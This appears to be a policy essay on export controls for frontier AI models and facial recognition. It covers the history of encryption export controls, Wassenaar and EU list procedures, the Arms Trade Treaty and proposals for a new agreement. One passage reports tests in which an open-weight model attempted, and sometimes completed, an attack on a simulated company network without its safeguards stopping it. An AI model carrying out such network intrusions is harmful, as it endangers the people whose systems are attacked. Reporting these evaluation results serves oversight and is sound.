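Critics of controls on AI often point to encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years and closed the case without charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later exported PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

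Companies that obeyed the rules sold weaker products abroad. Export versions of web browsers used 40-bit keys, so an attacker had to try at most 2⁴⁰ keys, about a trillion. In 1995, a French computer scientist used about 120 workstations to break a 40-bit key in eight days. The American versions used 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein also challenged the controls in court, suing for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review.

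Strong encryption then became standard in online shopping, banking and messaging, but software continued to support the weak versions long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the old export-grade keys, so a rule meant to weaken foreign security had also left Americans exposed.

Facial recognition is fairly similar to encryption. Many countries have suppliers, the basic methods are public, and a competent team with one server can train a face-matching model. Open-weight models, once released, are also like PGP.

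Closed frontier models differ from encryption software. A skilled programmer who knew the mathematics could write an encryption program without seeing anyone else's, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. A frontier model is also too large to smuggle out as a book. Kimi K3, printed with one character per parameter and 3,000 characters per page, would fill more than 900 million pages. Encryption software ran on the customer's own computer, whereas the supplier of a closed model keeps the model and can cut off access. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for model weights, which nobody reads, than for source code, which people write partly for others to read.

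Governments also have a stronger reason to control exports of frontier models than they had with encryption, even if they are no better at preventing copying. Encryption mainly protected its users, and governments objected because they could no longer read the messages. A frontier model can help a foreign user attack someone else's network.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of controls can accept much of this and reply that a leaky control still gives defenders time. Suppose a closed model can find a flaw in hospital software in March, and an open-weight model can do the same in August. A hospital that repairs the flaw within three months is safe before the ability becomes public, while one that takes a year is exposed for seven months.

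By July 2026, closed models were already losing their lead on some tasks. In tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models now trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

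The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this a backward-looking gap because it measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. It does not show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, or how much of the gap is due to export controls, since Chinese developers would probably have trailed by some months anyway. Only the extra months count as a benefit of the controls, and they must be weighed against the months that friendly defenders lose, as Britain's testers did when the June order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

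Researchers could estimate how many months restricting access adds by recording each new closed model's scores on secret tests, who has access to it, and when the first open-weight model matches those scores. If open-weight models take five months to match publicly available models but nine to match those limited to vetted partners, restricting access probably helps. The comparison would need care because companies tend to restrict the models that are already hardest to match.

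Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would avoid that problem, because they are the same model with different safeguards. If Fable 5's stronger safeguards restrict cyber skills but not mathematics, a distiller can copy its mathematical skills much more easily. Testers could measure how long open-weight models take to match Fable 5 in mathematics and Mythos 5 in cyber skills, then compare those lags with the lags for earlier models that had no such safeguards. If cyber skills took no longer to spread than before, the restrictions would have done little to delay them.

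## Whether states can agree on common rules

Export controls delay a customer for less time if it can find another supplier. A police force that cannot buy face-matching software in the United States can try Israel or China, and an army that is denied an American AI model can download a Chinese one. Shared controls would make switching harder, but governments would first have to agree on what to control and which sales to refuse.

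### How Wassenaar adopts a new entry

A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can propose a new entry on the control lists by submitting a draft to the other members. The members' technical specialists discuss it during the year, and the December plenary adopts the changes that every member accepts. Expertise France, a French government agency, describes this annual cycle for the munitions list. The EU copies that list into its own military list in the first half of the following year.

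The dual-use list takes longer to update. Wassenaar's decisions of December 2024 entered EU law in November 2025, and those of December 2025 followed in November 2026. If a government proposed a facial recognition entry in January 2027 and nobody objected, European exporters would probably need licences from about November 2028. Crowd-scanning software will still do much the same job by then, but a frontier model would probably have lost its lead long before.

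Any member can block a proposal. Russia belongs to Wassenaar and to the missile and nuclear suppliers' regimes, and SIPRI reports that it has been vetoing new entries on all three control lists. Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot examine each objection. But Russia has an obvious motive, because most Western members already refuse to sell it advanced technology, and a common entry would make the same technology harder to buy from members that have not joined the sanctions, such as India and Türkiye.

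Russia has not blocked every change. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed from the control lists some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement mentions neither AI models nor facial recognition. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, but members do not appear to have published any decisions from it by 8 December.

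### The European list without Russia

The European Union has bypassed the veto. Its dual-use regulation lets the European Commission change the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted, for instance as members of Wassenaar. On 23 May 2025 all the member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the Arrangement had not adopted them. The Commission relied on those commitments to add the items to the list in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). In the regulation's memorandum, it blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the regimes agreed in 2024.

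The resulting list took effect on 15 November 2025. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls the additions the "500-series", after their entry numbers. They include:

- quantum computers, the cooling systems they need and chips that work at very low temperatures;
- equipment for making and testing semiconductors, including lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon;
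- some advanced integrated circuits;
- machines that build metal parts layer by layer, and certain metal powders;
- technology for corrosion-resistant coatings.

These are mostly physical products that engineers already know how to measure, and none is an AI model or a facial recognition system. According to *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a set of slides on the new rules, the entry for cooling systems covers those that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. The entry for quantum computers uses the number of qubits (their basic units of information) and the error rate of a standard two-qubit operation. Frontier AI models have no comparable measure that everyone accepts.

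The EU has since updated the list again, with effect from 20 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the new version also includes extra commitments by member states. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters by the software company AEB, lists more chips and chipmaking equipment, machinery for silicon carbide fibres, technology for gas turbine compressors and some information security libraries. Again, the additions it describes include neither AI models nor facial recognition.

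EU governments have twice added items to export control lists without Russia's consent, and both times they seem to have left out frontier AI and facial recognition, so Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot be the only obstacle. There is no public sign that any Wassenaar member has proposed controls on either technology. Some EU governments opposed controls on biometrics when they negotiated the 2021 regulation, and may still oppose them.

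The EU method may also be harder to use for a completely new item. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the items the EU and other governments adopted in this way had already been proposed and discussed in Wassenaar. A European government that wanted to list facial recognition would have a stronger legal case if it first proposed the entry in Wassenaar, even if it expected Russia to refuse.

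### National lists and coalitions

Several governments acted before the EU did. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have national lists for emerging technologies, which may differ in wording and coverage. Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* adds the United Kingdom and warns of a patchwork of controls within the EU's single market. A company that is refused a licence in one country might arrange the sale through a subsidiary in another.

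EU law partly addresses the lack of common rules. Member states can control items missing from the EU's common list for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Commission publishes a compilation of these national controls, most recently in July 2026. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states can then require licences for the items in it.

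Suppose the Netherlands put crowd-scanning software on its national control list because of the risk to protesters, and a German company then agreed to sell similar software to a foreign police force. German officials could use the Dutch entry to require a licence for the sale, even if neither Germany's list nor the EU's covered the software. This is probably the quickest way to start controlling facial recognition in Europe, because it would not require all 27 EU governments to agree. But German officials would have to know about the sale and want to intervene. According to the slides on the EU rules, the national controls collected so far cover quantum technology, additive manufacturing and chipmaking equipment.

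A larger group has coordinated controls on Russia since 2022. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes a coalition of 39 members with "substantially similar export controls". The coalition includes the EU states, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which is a major chip producer but not a member of Wassenaar. It shows that governments can coordinate detailed controls without a treaty or Russia's consent.

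The states agreed quickly because they were responding to the same invasion and wanted to restrict the same two countries, Russia and Belarus. They have not agreed on which police forces should be denied facial recognition, or on whether a Chinese games company should be able to rent American chips. SIPRI's review of 2025 found that even Western arms embargoes on Russia became less closely aligned after a change in US policy.

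### No agreed reason to refuse a licence

Companies can use a shared list to check when they must apply for a licence, but officials also need to know when to refuse one. Treaties and export control regimes give them clear guidance on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann finds no equivalent for military AI. After years of discussion, states have not agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough that officials should restrict exports for them, and which officials should treat like any other military use of civilian technology.

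Two officials could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same application. For example, a foreign army might want a model to rank possible targets, with an officer approving each strike. One official might refuse because soldiers under pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendation, while the other might approve because a human makes the final decision. No specific international rule on AI exists for either of them to break.

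States have agreed on some broader rules. The Geneva Conventions oblige every state to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). Under the treaty, a government must refuse an arms export if it would break a UN arms embargo, or if the government knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, it must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, consider ways to reduce that risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

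These rules can apply to AI inside a weapon. If a party to the treaty exports a missile with a built-in target-recognition model, its officials have to assess the whole missile, including the risk that it will hit civilians. If the manufacturer sends the buyer a new model a year later, the treaty would not clearly require another assessment, even if the new model lets the missile target people that the old one could not recognise. This is because the treaty has no category for software and covers parts only when they are exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble a weapon. The update might still need a licence under national law. Crowd-scanning software sold to a police force is not a conventional weapon, so the treaty does not apply to it.

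Treaty members could narrow this gap by using a common control list. Speaking at their August conference as head of the Wassenaar secretariat, Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, offered the munitions list as a template for national lists. A working group had recommended further talks on national lists and possibly an informal group to study existing ones. The munitions list includes software specially designed for weapons, so it would cover the missile's new model but not the general-purpose products that armies buy.

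Talks on autonomous weapons could eventually give states a clearer reason to refuse some exports. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also works by consensus. The talks mainly concern how weapons are developed and used, but a binding ban would affect transfers too, because states could hardly license a component for a weapon they had agreed to prohibit. In 2026, Brockmann found no convention or clear norm that officials could apply.

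The UN General Assembly has also adopted a resolution on military AI, sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands, for three years in a row, according to Korea.net's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Such resolutions do not bind governments, so this one does not require officials to refuse any sale.

The European Commission's 2026 report counts 320 licence applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, most of them for systems that intercept telecommunications. Authorities granted 293 and refused 13, or about 4 per cent of those they decided. The low refusal rate does not prove that they were careless, because companies may avoid applying for sales they expect officials to refuse, and the totals do not describe the buyers. But adding facial recognition to a control list could likewise lead to few refusals unless governments also agreed on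 what would justify one.

### The case for acting alone

A government that acts alone can move much faster. The US order on Anthropic's models took effect the day the company received it, and the November rule on remote access to chips was in force before the public could comment. Going through the Wassenaar Arrangement would have taken at least a year and given Russia a veto.

A government acting alone can also get other countries to adopt its controls if it has enough influence over suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports that the Netherlands restricted their export to China under American pressure. The EU list now contains a lithography entry that applies in all 27 member states. A control that one government demanded thus became part of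 a common system, though the Commission also wanted that system to keep member states from facing such pressure alone.

This strategy works best when there are few suppliers. The United States has considerable influence over AI chips and, for now, the strongest closed models. It has much less influence over facial recognition, because Chinese companies already sell more of it abroad than American companies do, and a competent team can train its own software cheaply.

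Other governments can also retaliate. SIPRI says China has strengthened its export controls since 2020 and used them to respond to other governments' actions, mainly those of the United States. Its restrictions on critical minerals can affect manufacturers in countries that had no part in the dispute. A government should count possible retaliation among a control's drawbacks, though retaliation does not show that the control was a mistake.

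The June order also gave allies a reason to distrust American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at a British university, point out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access. They argue that a government can now withdraw frontier models within days, regardless of alliances. They want smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, share computing power with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup.

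Their advice creates a problem for the United States. The most popular open-weight models are Chinese, so an allied hospital or ministry that wants protection from an American order may come to depend on a Chinese developer for new versions.

The temporary loss of access by Britain's AI Security Institute is firmer evidence of harm than the views of Woodward and Rogoyski, because it interrupted an ally's safety tests. Woodward and Rogoyski do not speak for the British government, and they do not measure how many customers changed suppliers after June. Contracts signed since then would show whether the distrust lasted. If allied governments had renewed most of their American contracts without new guarantees, the order would have done the United States less harm than its critics fear.

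### What an agreement would need to contain

No existing group includes all the main suppliers. The table compares four possible starting points.

| Group | United States | China | Israel | Russia | How it could add a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member | Outside | Outside | Member | Every member must agree |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Signed only | Member | Signed only | Outside | Three-quarters majority as a last resort, binding only on members that accept the change |
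| EU dual-use list | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Commitments by EU member states |
| Coalition on Russia sanctions | Member | Outside | Outside | Target of the controls | Each member changes its own law |

An agreement on facial recognition should start with a common definition of the product. The most practical definition would be software that searches for people who have not enrolled themselves. The agreement should cover searches that suppliers run on their own servers as well as copies of the software, or suppliers would move the service online to avoid the controls.

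Governments would also need a common rule for deciding licence applications. They could agree to refuse a licence if the police had used such systems to arrest peaceful protesters and the supplier could not prevent this from happening again. A court that supervised searches, or a technical limit on who could be added to the watch list, would count in the buyer's favour. Military sales would need a similar test based on the law of war and on how soldiers check a match before acting on it.

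Members should then tell each other when they refuse an export. EU governments already consult one another when an exporter applies for a transaction essentially identical to one that another member state has refused. If Germany refused a sale to a police force, Italian officials would know before an Italian company applied to make the same sale. Extending this practice to the United States, Britain and Japan would prevent some buyers from trying one country after another.

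Israel would be the most important addition to common rules on facial recognition exports, because its companies sell the technology to armies and police forces. It is not a Wassenaar member but bases its dual-use controls on the Wassenaar list. Adding facial recognition to that list could therefore restrict Israeli exporters, whereas an EU control would do so only if Israel chose to copy it. Neither would cover Chinese suppliers.

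Rules on frontier models would have to involve a different group of countries. The United States and China produce nearly all of these models, so an agreement between those two would matter more than one among the other 41 members of Wassenaar. They would have to agree on whether using a model online counts as an export, a question on which they took opposite positions in 2026. They would also need a shared way to test models for dangerous abilities, with results both trusted.

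An agreement on models would have to apply before developers publish the weights. If it exempted every public release, as current rules do, either country could meet its terms while publishing a model that any army could download. The governments could require tests before release and hold back only models that gave users a serious new ability to cause harm. China would have to restrict a type of release that has brought its companies many foreign users, so it would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

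Other countries would have little reason to support such an agreement if it let two governments cut off their hospitals and cyber defenders overnight. The agreement could include Woodward and Rogoyski's access guarantees, for example as a notice period and continued service for approved public bodies while officials investigated a risk. Both governments would still want to be able to act at once in an emergency, but they could limit an emergency order to a few weeks unless they showed the affected countries evidence for extending it.
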